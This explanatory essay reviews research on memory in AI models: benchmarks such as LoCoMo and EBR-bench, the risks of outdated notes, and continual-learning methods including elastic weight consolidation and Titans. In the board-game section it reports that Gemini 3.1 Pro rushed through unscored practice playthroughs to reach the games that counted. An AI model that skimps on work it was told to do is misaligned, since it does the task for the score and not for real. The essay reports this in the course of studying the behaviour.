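Most developers of memory systems report scores on LoCoMo, a 2024 benchmark of long conversations between two people. The version now in use has 1,540 questions about ten conversations of roughly 16,000 tokens each, according to *RecMem* (2026). Some questions need one fact from one session, while others involve the order of events or general knowledge. *Beyond Recall* (2026) lists published scores of 32.1% for GPT-4-turbo in 2024, 87.9% for people, and 91.6% for Mem0's production system. The last two scores may not be comparable, because Mem0's 2025 grading instructions tell the judging model to be generous. LongMemEval, another common test, uses longer chat histories. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) describes a version with about 500 questions, each with a history of around 115,000 tokens.

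A LoCoMo conversation now fits in a context window, so a model can read all of it. This makes the benchmark a poor test of whether an assistant needs notes, but a good way to compare notes with the record they came from. *MemoryTax* (Peng, 2026) made this comparison using one conversation of 419 turns and 152 questions. It also tested having a model read the whole conversation, the three search methods described above, and coding agents that could search the raw log with their own tools. The most successful coding agent was Pi.

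| Method | What the model sees | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | The whole conversation | 74% | 92% | 95% |
| BM25 | The eight best matches and neighbouring turns | 74% | 82% | 90% |
| Mem0 | 200 extracted facts | 78% | 80% | 95% |
| Zep | 20 links from the graph | 43% | 51% | 87% |
| Pi | Whatever it finds in the raw log | 63% | 91% | 99% |

Mem0 did better than the full conversation only with GPT-4o-mini, by far the weakest model. With Claude Opus 5.5, Pi had one answer marked wrong, because of an error in the answer key. Most of Pi's lead came from captions for shared photos, which its file included but the other methods never received. On the 88 questions that didn't depend on a photo, Pi scored 100%, and Mem0 and the full conversation each scored 99%.

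The costs differed more. With Claude Opus 5.5, the whole run cost $6.95 with Pi and $17.84 with the full conversation, whereas writing Mem0's notes cost $25.88 before it answered any questions. Each later question cost less with Mem0 than with the full conversation, but it would have taken 596 questions to recover the initial cost. Peng ran each combination only once, so gaps of a few points in the table may be due to chance.

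Peng also swapped the models that wrote and read the notes, which directly tests Adler and Zehavi's argument. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87% with the Zep graph it had written but only 45% with the one GPT-4o-mini had written. GPT-4o-mini scored 43% with that graph, so using a stronger reader barely helped. The drop was smaller with Mem0, from 95% to 84%. An assistant that kept only its old notes would therefore be limited by the judgement of the model that wrote them. If it also kept the transcripts, it could rewrite the notes.

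Purpose-built memory systems did worse on a harder test, *MemDerive* (2026). Its questions are about data that change over time, and many require combining several events. The model scored between 30% and 48% with four memory systems, 58% with plain BM25 search, and 80% with the full record. It scored 96% when the evaluators supplied exactly the right events, which took up only 712 tokens on average, so the main difficulty was finding them.

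The memory systems answered 73–93% of the questions that depended on one event, but only 15–27% of those that depended on ten or more. Mem0 also did worse with older evidence, scoring 83% when the evidence was in the most recent quarter and 26% when it was in the oldest.

On this evidence, a plain searchable log does at least as well as a specialised memory if the model is good enough to search it. *MemOps* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier benchmark of group conversations. The specialised systems might do better in settings that suit them, but *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) finds that developers have tuned most of them to a single setting, often chat over several sessions. These results don't show what works best for someone with years of chats. Peng's conversation was short enough for the model to read in full, and a plain search that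 answers 58% of questions isn't good enough to rely on.

### Why an outdated memory can be worse than none

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has returned home from Singapore asks which takeaway restaurants are still open. An assistant relying on an old note about the trip recommends all-night restaurants in Singapore. Without memory, it would have to ask where the user was.

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of harm with a simulated agent that chooses a tool for each of 160 tasks. Its memory records which tools have worked on which types of task. The rule for which tools work is stable for the first 40 tasks, drifts slightly over the next 40, and reverses without notice for another 40 before the old rule returns. An append-only memory, which keeps every record active, worked well at first. During the reversal it succeeded on 21.0% of tasks, while an agent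 with no memory succeeded on 30.9%. This often-repeated comparison therefore applies only to the phase in which the remembered rule is wrong. The agent was also a fixed program, not a language model, and was run 50 times with different random tasks.

The agent without memory had no reason to favour the old tool and was sometimes right, while the agent with memory kept finding records of the old tool's success and kept choosing it. A better search wouldn't have helped, because those records were the most relevant. Replacing each old record with the latest one also gave 21.0%, because in this test that method stored only successes, and an agent that keeps choosing the wrong tool has no new successes to store.

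Zhou and colleagues' solution is to count failures as well. If a record has been right $s$ times and wrong $f$ times, the program estimates the chance that it still holds as

$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

The program retires a record if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. A tool with ten successes would need 25 failures to reach that point, so a second test retires any record whose recent success rate is below 0.34. With these tests, the agent succeeded on 95.0% of tasks during the reversal. The program archives retired records and can restore them if the old rule returns.

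According to Zhou and colleagues, memory does more harm than good when $\xi\eta > b$, where $\xi$ is the probability that an outdated note reaches the agent, $\eta$ is the probability that the agent then follows it, and $b$ is the benefit from notes that are still true. If an outdated note reaches the agent on 80% of tasks and the agent follows it half the time, it causes errors on 40% of tasks. The notes that are still true would have to raise the success rate by more than 40 percentage points for memory to help overall.

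In practice, outdated notes can cause a language model to give many wrong answers, although it could in principle make $\eta$ small by noticing that a newer note contradicts the old one. When Zhou and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-v4-Flash answer questions about facts that later statements had replaced, it scored 58.3% with a memory that kept every version and 89.0% with one that kept only the latest.

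Some errors arise earlier, when the system updates its notes. In *StaleBench* (2026), a smaller language model relabelled the old memory during an update but left its text unchanged, while a larger one replaced the text with the current value.

Indirect changes are harder to handle. Suppose the user moves from Leeds to Lisbon. The assistant's notes about her dentist and commute are now wrong too, although she hasn't mentioned either. Zhou and colleagues' method compares only records filed under the same heading, so it would leave these notes in place. *STALE* (2026), which has 400 scenarios of changed circumstances, found these knock-on changes especially difficult for models. Models that recognised a memory as outdated also didn't always act on the new information, and they were easily misled by questions that assumed the old fact was still true.

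### The dispute over whether notes are memory

In September 2026, Reece quoted the technology writer Ben Thompson's view that "AGI is AI that learns continuously" and that current language models don't. Reece accepted the definition but thought memory had become so good that "it's almost indistinguishable from learning", citing a 7 MB folder of small text files that Codex had written and how much Codex seemed to know because of them. *When Memories Get Good* similarly predicts that better notes, and models that read long contexts more reliably, will provide a "prosaic" form of continual learning over 2026 and 2027 without a theoretical breakthrough.

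Thompson is right about how the notes work. If Reece deleted the folder, the model would be as it was before the first note. But the whole system could still have memory, if the test is whether it can use in September what it learned in March.

The benchmark results support Reece for simple questions. When one recorded fact is enough to answer a question, the better systems usually find it, and a user might not notice any difference from a person who remembered. The difference should become obvious when an answer depends on ten events scattered over a year, since the memory systems in *MemDerive* got at least 73% of such questions wrong.

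A saved note has no effect until it is in the context window. A parent who hears "birthday cake" remembers their child's peanut allergy without having to look it up, but an assistant's software has to work out from the request that a note about peanuts is relevant. Researchers are trying to avoid that step by changing the model's weights, which has its own difficulties. People can read and correct notes more easily than weights, and *Is this machine playing?* gives this as a reason to keep using notes even as context windows grow.

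Reece's claim, however, was about learning, which includes more than keeping facts. A technician who reads in her log that the guide rail came loose in March may be no quicker at diagnosing the next fault, because that depends on whether her experience has improved her skill.

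## Whether AI agents improve with practice

To test whether AI agents improve with practice, researchers give an agent a series of similar tasks, let it keep notes or earlier messages, and check whether the experience helps. In July 2026, the leading agents didn't improve at all on one such test, a board game. Within months, a few were improving almost as much as people do.

### Ten rounds of an obscure game

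The research group Epoch AI built its test around Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game in which the player explores a wilderness, gets past obstacles and pursues objectives. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains that the developers wanted a game obscure enough that models were unlikely to have memorised it in training. The game also involves very little spatial reasoning, so weak visual perception can't be the main reason for a low score. Even an experienced player needs two to four hours for the five in-game days that the test covers, and mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs.

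By default, an agent plays ten times. The first eight playthroughs are practice, and its score is the better of the last two. There are 21 objectives, which are missions, rewards and notable events, and the agent has to find out for itself what they are. It gets the rulebook, a tool for looking up cards, a map, and a directory for writing and editing notes. For most models, the harness compacts the history whenever it reaches 250,000 tokens, which happens several times in each playthrough. The agent can therefore carry a lesson from the first playthrough to the tenth only through its notes or the compacted summaries.

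For comparison, Epoch AI recruited 15 people in the summer of 2026, mostly to play under the same conditions. Two dropped out early, and Epoch AI excluded their results. The others played through a text interface for $30 an hour, with a bonus for reaching 10 objectives, which at the time counted as "better than AI", and a larger one for reaching 15. The best human score so far is 21 out of 21. The recruits came from the developers' own networks and some already knew the game, so their average doesn't represent a typical beginner. Excluding the two dropouts may also have raised it.

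### Separating learning from skill

A model may score well in its tenth playthrough because it practiced or because it was that good from the start. To tell these apart, Epoch AI also runs each model with only two playthroughs and instructs it to score as high as possible immediately. The learning score is the ten-playthrough result minus the two-playthrough result.

Suppose a model completes 9 and 12 objectives in the last two of its ten playthroughs, so its result is 12. In a separate short run it completes 7 and 8, so its result there is 8. Its learning score is 12 − 8 = 4. If its result in the short run had also been 12, its learning score would be zero, although it would be just as good a player.

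Both results are the better of two attempts, so a lucky game is about as likely to raise one as the other, but luck can still distort the difference between them. Epoch AI now repeats each experiment about five times. If the standard deviation between runs were 3 objectives, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of $3\sqrt{2/5} \approx 1.9$. A learning score of 2 could then easily be due to chance, while a score of 5 probably wouldn't be.

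Epoch AI measures how much people learn by subtracting their result in the first two playthroughs from their result in the last two, because it can't erase their memory of the game. This may overstate their learning, since they knew the early games wouldn't count and might have tried less hard. Epoch AI reviewed the transcripts and found nobody who treated those games as if they didn't matter.

### Why practice didn't help in July

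In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each played the game up to 30 times, and their scores stayed roughly flat. An expert completed 20 objectives. The models weren't hopeless by a beginner's standard, since Epoch AI guessed that a new human player would complete between 0 and 8 in a first game, usually towards the lower end. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

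The agents' worst tactical weakness was fatigue, the game's version of damage. A player's deck has 24 cards, fatigue removes cards from it, and the in-game day ends when the deck runs out. The expert took about 0.6 fatigue per round and got about 15 rounds a day. Random play gave 3.5 fatigue and 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 fatigue, which gave them 7.7 rounds. All these figures fit a formula in which each round uses up one card plus the fatigue:

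$$\text{rounds per day} \approx \frac{24}{1 + \text{fatigue per round}}.$$

An agent that reduced its fatigue from 2.1 to 1.0 would get 12 rounds a day, an increase of more than 50%. It would have to deal with hostile creatures before pursuing objectives, but the agents often pursued the objectives first.

The agents also explored too little. Players build their deck before each playthrough, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. The main choices are four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles, which give 32 types of deck. Agents could use 80% of their playthroughs for practice, so they had good reason to try many types. But each model used a single type in 50% to 100% of its practice playthroughs. Opus 4.8 tried only a fifth to a quarter as many decks as the older Opus 4.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended practice playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as it could to reach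 the ones that counted.

Better memory wouldn't have fixed this, because an agent that always plays the same deck has nothing to write down about the others. Similarly, the technician would have learned little about the jams if she had never varied the speed of the line.

Epoch AI then gave the agents a strategy guide written by an experienced player, and they completed between 2 and 3.5 more objectives than in the ordinary ten-playthrough setup. So the agents could make some use of good notes that they hadn't managed to write themselves. But they still performed far below the expert, even though Epoch AI considered the guide essentially the answer key. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

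### Gains by October, and one powerful card

When Epoch AI introduced the learning score in late July, the models' scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other frontier models completed two to three more. Epoch AI also observed that more capable models had begun to write better notes.

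In the meantime, GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, the staff page of one of the benchmark's developers. It did so by exploiting a single card that bypasses much of the game's fatigue management and travel. The rules allow this, and the best human player had used the same card. Earlier models had played it too, but none had exploited it fully.

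On 22 September, Epoch AI removed the card from the game and all the reference material so that the test would measure broad skill rather than a model's ability to find "one weird trick". It retested several other leading models without the card and found no significant drop in scores, so older scores are probably still comparable.

The ban is reasonable, but it also removes a possible example of the learning the test was designed to detect. A technician who discovers that one setting prevents nearly every jam has learned something useful about her machine. However, the perfect scores don't show that Astra learned the trick by practising. It might have worked out the card's potential from the text before its first move, which would show skill at reading rules. Comparing runs of ten playthroughs with runs of two could settle this. If Astra did equally well in the shorter runs, the extra practice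 added nothing.

The newest results no longer depend on the card. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Opus 5.5 gained five objectives but isn't among them, probably because the gain came from only one setting.

The finding that the models improved almost as much as humans could be off in either direction. If people held back in their unscored early games, their improvement looks larger than it was, and the models are even closer to them. But some of the people had played before and had less left to learn, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

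### Did the test hold the agents back?

Generality Labs, an auditing organisation that Epoch AI hired, reviewed the first version of the benchmark in July 2026. It praised the game as a test but thought the setup might hide how well the agents could learn, a problem evaluators call under-elicitation.

The auditors' most specific complaint was that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes instead of the long-term strategy they needed. They suggested forcing the agents to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI refused because it considers keeping notes in order part of the ability it is measuring. It gave a similar reason for not warning agents before each compaction.

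The auditors also wanted the agents to have much more practice. Epoch AI tried 18 playthroughs, found little effect for the cost, and went back to ten. To isolate the effects of notes and compaction, the auditors suggested runs without them. Epoch AI thought this was impractical and offered the two-playthrough comparison as an approximation.

Compaction settings affect agents' performance. Epoch AI found that with a threshold of 250,000 tokens instead of one near 90% of the context window, GPT-5.5 did 13.3 percentage points better and Claude Fable 5 did 11.9 points worse. These differences equal about 2.8 and 2.5 objectives, as much as most frontier models gained from practice in October. A poor choice of threshold could therefore hide a model's ability to learn, or make one model look better than another for reasons unrelated to learning.

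Epoch AI accepts that its benchmark probably doesn't measure the most that models could learn, and says it prefers to test them "out of the box". That is a sensible way to find out what an ordinary user will get. But the flat scores in July came from models in a simple harness, so they don't show that the same models can't learn under better conditions. However, other harnesses didn't help much in a few trials.

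### Learning in six kinds of work

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in six domains in June 2026: software engineering, radio monitoring, disease forecasting, database queries, poker and sales forecasting. Each task is a series of problems that share a hidden pattern, such as an opponent's strategy or the layout of a codebase. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience with early problems should help with later ones.

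In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. An agent that has worked out the price formats shouldn't need to investigate them again. Halfway through, the table names and formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

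To isolate learning, Asawa and colleagues run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem. The gain is the reward with experience minus the reward without it. An agent that uses 3 of its 15 queries with experience and 9 without earns rewards of 0.8 and 0.4, a gain of 0.4. This method cancels out the difficulty of the question, which comparing early and late results wouldn't do.

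They then divide the average gain by the most the system could have gained:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{experienced}} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}.$$

Epoch AI's learning score counts every extra objective equally, so a player who improves from 8 objectives to 12 gets the same score, 4, as one who improves from 16 to 20. Dividing the gain by the number of objectives the player had left corrects this weakness. The first player gained 4 of 13 remaining objectives, or 31%, and the second gained 4 of 5, or 80%.

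The gain varied greatly by task. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window, learned most clearly in sales forecasting and radio monitoring. It gained very little in software engineering, poker or disease forecasting. The disease studies contain confounders, and every system seems to have mistaken correlations for causal effects, which would limit how much more experience could help.

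The radio task also shows that an agent's score can improve without the agent becoming more skilled. The agent has to report which channels are in use, including those of transmitters that are currently silent. Suppose three transmitters occupy 18, 22 and 20 MHz of bandwidth, and the third is silent. An agent that sees only the current scan reports 40 of the 60 MHz and scores 0.67, while one that remembers the third transmitter from an earlier scan can score 1. Remembering it is useful, but a simple list of past signals would produce the same improvement.

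### Full histories and designed memories

Asawa and colleagues compared several ways to carry experience from one problem to the next. The simplest was in-context learning, which keeps the whole history in the context window for as long as it fits. Others gave the model a notepad or used the memory system Mem0. Another, ACE, keeps a playbook of lessons and updates it after each problem. They also tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which compact long histories.

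| System | Model | Normalised gain | Normalised reward | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 22.3% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 19.0% | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 15.1% | $18.30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | 10.2% | $49.60 |
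| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 3.5% | $31.50 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% ± 3.8 | 8.0% | $7.60 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 6.6% | $27.20 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% ± 3.0 | −0.2% | $13.30 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 4.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 8.0% | $14.30 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | −5.6% | $15.20 |

The reward column shows each system's overall performance, on a scale where 0% is GPT-5.4's score when it starts afresh on every problem and 100% is the maximum score. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

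Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems. This is true of the best system and most of the direct comparisons, but not all. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as the full history at the same cost, although its overall reward was lower. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did slightly better than the full history. The evidence is strongest against ACE, which cost more than three times as much as the full history with the same model and gained less than half as much.

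Keeping the full history avoids the loss of detail that Adler and Zehavi warned about, whereas a false lesson in a notepad or playbook can mislead the agent on every later problem. But the series are only tens of problems long, and keeping everything would be much less practical over a year of work.

All of these models date from April 2026 or earlier. Snorkel AI, whose researchers helped develop the benchmark, has a leaderboard for it. Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 were still the only models in its top four places when the company's other leaderboards already included Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The newer models are probably missing because nobody has submitted them. Epoch AI's board game results suggest that they might do considerably better.

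### Keeping old lessons while learning new ones

Halfway through the database task, an agent has to replace its information about the table names but should keep its information about the products. Researchers call the ability to take in new information plasticity and the ability to retain useful old information stability. Too much of one can damage the other. An agent that relies on its first conclusions will be slow to detect the change, and one that attends mainly to recent results will discard lessons that still apply.

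Asawa and colleagues measure stability by the gain on the first problem after the conditions change, when the agent has no feedback on the new conditions and must rely on earlier lessons. They measure plasticity by the gain on the problems that follow. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable but adapted less well. Systems with full histories and Claude Code adapted fairly fast. GPT-5.4 with a full history had almost no stability, so nearly all of its gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions, and it lost much of the benefit when they changed.

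The stability figures are based on few observations. For example, the database changes only once, so only one of the 40 questions in each run comes immediately after a change. But the pattern matches the failures that Asawa and colleagues describe, in which agents held on to early mistakes despite feedback or gave too much weight to the latest problems.

### Strong models that learn little

A model's general ability didn't predict its gain on Continual Learning Bench. Opus 4.7, a newer and generally stronger model than Sonnet 4.6, gained less from a full history, though their confidence intervals overlap. Gemini 3 Flash, built for speed, gained 16.4%, while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%, and their intervals don't overlap. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved with experience but still did worse than GPT-5.4 did without any.

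Chen (2026), in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*, reports that frontier models went within months from barely beating that card game to winning over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. This progress came from companies training better models, so it doesn't show that any one model improved by playing.

Whether an agent improves with practice can matter more to an employer than its starting score. If one agent solves 60% of a factory's faults and never improves, another that starts at 40% and improves by 3 percentage points a week will overtake it in the seventh week. Epoch AI points out that an agent that learns in use could also acquire a dangerous ability after passing its safety tests.

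The two abilities aren't independent, however. A model with fixed weights learns from practice mostly by choosing what to try, recording why it worked, and revising the record when it turns out to be wrong. A more capable model should be better at all of these, and the rise in Epoch AI's learning scores suggests that the newest models are. But practice doesn't change these models, and Asawa and colleagues didn't test any systems that change their weights as they work.

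## Neural networks that keep learning after training

The agents in the last section could learn only through notes and earlier messages, because their weights stayed fixed. In principle, the program that trained a model could keep adjusting its weights after every conversation. Companies usually stop training at release because training on new material tends to make a network worse at what it learned before, and because a fixed model is cheaper to run and easier to test. Researchers have found several ways to reduce this loss, and Google has built experimental models, called Titans and Hope, that change some of their weights as they process text.

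### How new training overwrites old knowledge

Suppose a tiny network predicts how many times a day a bottling line will jam. It has two weights. The first, $w$, applies to every line, and the second, $v$, applies only to lines with a new type of filling unit:

$$\text{jams per day} = w + v u,$$

where $u$ is 1 if the line has the new unit and 0 if it doesn't. The factory's old line jams twice a day, and training on its records has set $w$ to 2. The other weight is still 0.

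The factory then opens a line with the new unit, and that line jams five times a day. The network predicts 2, which is 3 too low. Raising either weight would reduce the error equally, so the training program raises both by the same amount and stops at $w = 3.5$ and $v = 1.5$. The prediction for the new line is now correct, but the network now predicts 3.5 jams a day for the old line, which it used to get right.

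Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The network could have stored both facts, since $w = 2$ and $v = 3$ would fit both lines. It lost the old one because the training program had only the new line's records, which did not require $w$ to stay at 2. In a language model, billions of weights each affect many tasks, so training on one subject can damage performance on unrelated ones. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports that training all of a model's weights on trivia questions taught it little of the new material and severely reduced its ability to solve school mathematics problems.

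### When a network stops being able to learn

A network can also lose its plasticity, which means it gets worse at learning anything new. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), and published a later version in *Nature* in 2024. They trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each to tell two kinds of image apart. They scored each network only on its current task, so forgetting earlier tasks couldn't directly lower the score. Accuracy still fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler linear network's.

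One cause is that some of the network's units, or artificial neurons, stop responding. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If its weights drift until it outputs zero for every example, small changes to the weights no longer affect the error, so the training program has no information about how to repair the unit. More generally, a new network's random weights give it a variety of units to build on, and training gradually reduces that variety.

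Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, restores some of it. Ordinary backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts the weight accordingly. Continual backpropagation also estimates how much each unit contributes to the rest of the network, and regularly resets a small fraction of the least useful ones. A reset unit gets new random input weights, but its output weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb the network's predictions before it has learned something. The method maintained plasticity throughout Dohare and colleagues' image experiments, and it also worked in a preliminary test of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

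A network can suffer from one of these problems without the other. According to *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024), linear networks keep their plasticity even when they have many layers, but they can represent only linear relationships. The jam predictor is linear, so it can forget the old line but can always learn about a new one. Continual backpropagation also helps a network keep learning without preventing forgetting, since resetting idle units doesn't by itself stop training from overwriting the busy ones.

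### Fast and slow learning in the brain

People learn new things every day without losing most of what they knew. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed an explanation now known as complementary learning systems theory. The hippocampus quickly records particular events, while the neocortex slowly learns general patterns from many events. The brain reactivates recent memories, especially during sleep, and the neocortex absorbs them a little at a time alongside older ones. If the neocortex changed as quickly as the hippocampus, each new event could overwrite older knowledge.

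On this theory, the technician's hippocampus would store a memory of the March jam after a single experience, while her general sense of how bottling machines fail would develop over years.

A language model's context window and weights resemble these fast and slow systems, but nothing moves from the context window into the weights. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form new lasting ones.

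### Replay, protected weights and memory slots

The remedy closest to the theory is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. If the training program had alternated between records from the two bottling lines, it would have reached $w = 2$ and $v = 3$. But replay requires storing the old data, and each round of training takes longer as the data accumulate. It also doesn't always work. *NeuroSynth* (2026), which describes a system modelled on the hippocampus and cortex, notes that new updates can still overwrite what the network learned from earlier tasks.

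Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, doesn't need the old data. After the first task, it records the value of each weight, $\theta_i^*$, and estimates the weight's importance, $F_i$, from how strongly small changes to it affect the network's predictions. During the second task, the training program minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2.$$

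The first term is the error on the new task. The second is a penalty for moving important weights away from their old values, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. In the jam predictor, $v$ has no effect on the old line, so its importance is zero and it can change without penalty. The penalty is zero only when $w = 2$, and the error on the new line is zero when $w + v = 5$. The program therefore ends at $w = 2$ and $v = 3$, without using the old records again.

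The method works less well when the old knowledge becomes wrong. Suppose the old line wears out and starts to jam four times a day. If the penalty counts as much as the new error, $w$ will settle at 3, halfway between the old value and the correct one. *NeuroSynth* also warns that strong constraints may make it harder for a network to adapt to later tasks. One possible reason is that most weights eventually become important to some earlier task, which leaves few free to change.

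Another approach is to store new knowledge in its own part of the network. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) uses language models with a large table of memory slots. The model uses only a few slots for each token. When it learns a new document, the training program changes only the slots most specific to that document. The program finds these slots with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to identify the distinctive words in a text.

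Suppose reading the document activates slot A 30 times and slot B 10 times. In 1,000 batches of ordinary text, slot A is active in 900 and slot B in only 9. A standard version of the formula gives A a score of $30 \times \ln(1001/901) \approx 3$ and B a score of $10 \times \ln(1001/10) \approx 46$. The program would therefore update B but not A, which many other texts depend on.

When the model learned the same amount of new knowledge by each method, its score on a set of general questions fell by 89% with updates to all its weights, 71% with a LoRA adapter, and 11% with sparse updates. The tests covered only facts, though, and the paper acknowledges that looking facts up in a database is currently the natural solution. A skill such as diagnosing faults might be harder to store in a few slots.

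Continual learning can already be worth its cost in narrow systems. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested it on Bosch data covering 25 product configurations over five years. The machines produced too much sensor data for the company to keep it all and repeatedly retrain on it. Continual learning methods reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, including ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. But the task was always to predict when a machine would need maintenance, and only the products changed. A general system would also have to retain its knowledge of unrelated subjects.

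### Titans: a memory that changes during reading

A language model can also treat the text in front of it as training data. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) illustrates the idea with a toy model that has no attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer compare each token with earlier ones. Without it, the model can use only the latest token to predict the next. But if it adjusts its weights after every token, they gradually come to hold information about the earlier text. The rule is ordinary training applied during use:

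$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1}).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the error in predicting token $t$. The gradient, $\nabla\ell_t$, gives the direction of weight change that increases the error fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step in the opposite direction.

Such a memory is attractive partly because attention is expensive. Its cost grows with the square of the length of the text, so a document twice as long takes about four times as much computation. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, keep attention for a limited stretch of recent text and add a small network, the neural memory, for everything earlier. The model converts each token into two lists of numbers, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and the memory has to learn to produce the value when given the key. Its error is $\ell = \lVert M(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$, and its weights change as follows:

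$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t g_t$$

$$M_t = (1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1} + S_t$$

The gradient of the error for token $x_t$, written $g_t$, measures how surprising the token is, and $\theta_t$ sets how much that gradient changes the memory. Suppose the memory is a single number, the key is 1, the value is 4 and $\theta_t$ is 0.25. If the memory contains 0, the gradient is −8 and the memory changes by 2. If it already contains 3.5, the gradient is only −1 and the memory changes by 0.25. An unusual fault in a maintenance log would therefore change the memory more than a routine entry. The term $\eta_t S_{t-1}$ carries over some of the surprise from earlier tokens, so the memory also stores details that come just after an unexpected event.

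The memory also discards a fraction $\alpha_t$ of its contents at each token. If $\alpha_t$ were always 0.01, about 37% of a stored item would remain after 100 further tokens. The model sets $\alpha_t$ separately for each token, so it can keep everything at one point and clear the memory at another. When Behrouz and colleagues removed forgetting, the memory's accuracy on long texts fell from 92.7% to 85.6%, because old material took up space needed for new material.

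Titans models are small, with 170 million to 760 million weights. At the largest size, the two best versions averaged 52.5% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 48.6% for an ordinary transformer. On the hardest test of finding an item hidden in 16,000 tokens, the best version scored 95.2%, while three other designs that also compress earlier text scored zero.

Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt the system because Google hadn't released its code and the paper left some details unclear. The memory helped consistently, but the whole system didn't always beat established models. On a standard measure of how well it recommended films, for example, it scored 0.44 with the memory and 0.34 without it, while an older system scored 0.45. They also froze the rest of the model and trained only the memory on new articles. Its scores barely changed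 over 50 passes through the data and then slowly declined, possibly because the frozen part kept producing the same keys and values however the memory changed. They tested a lightweight version on sequences of at most 512 tokens, so the results are limited evidence of how Titans performs on very long texts, but they suggest that attaching an adjustable memory to a fixed model may not be enough for it to learn.

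Titans also keeps no memory from one session to the next. *Nested Learning*, which shares three authors with *Titans*, classifies this kind of memory as in-context learning, because what the model has learned disappears along with the context. Without a way to save the memory, Titans would fail to identify the botanist two days later, as GPT-5 did.

### Hope: blocks that update at different speeds

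*Nested Learning* introduced Hope to add slower forms of memory. In a transformer, attention takes account of every new token, while the feedforward blocks, which hold much of the model's general knowledge, never change after training. Hope fills the range between these extremes by replacing each feedforward block with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. A block with interval $C$ updates its weights once every $C$ tokens, using the sum of the gradients from those tokens.

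Suppose three blocks update every 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens while the model reads a long manual. After 2,500 tokens, the first block has changed five times, the second once and the third not at all. If the first has overwritten something from the opening pages, the second may still have it. Training also links the blocks' starting weights, which can allow knowledge lost from one block to return from another. Only a small part of the network changes at any time, which limits the computation required.

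Hope has a second adaptive part, a modified version of Titans. In the original Titans, the rules that turn tokens into keys and values are fixed after training, but in Hope they also change as the model processes text, as do the settings for learning speed and forgetting.

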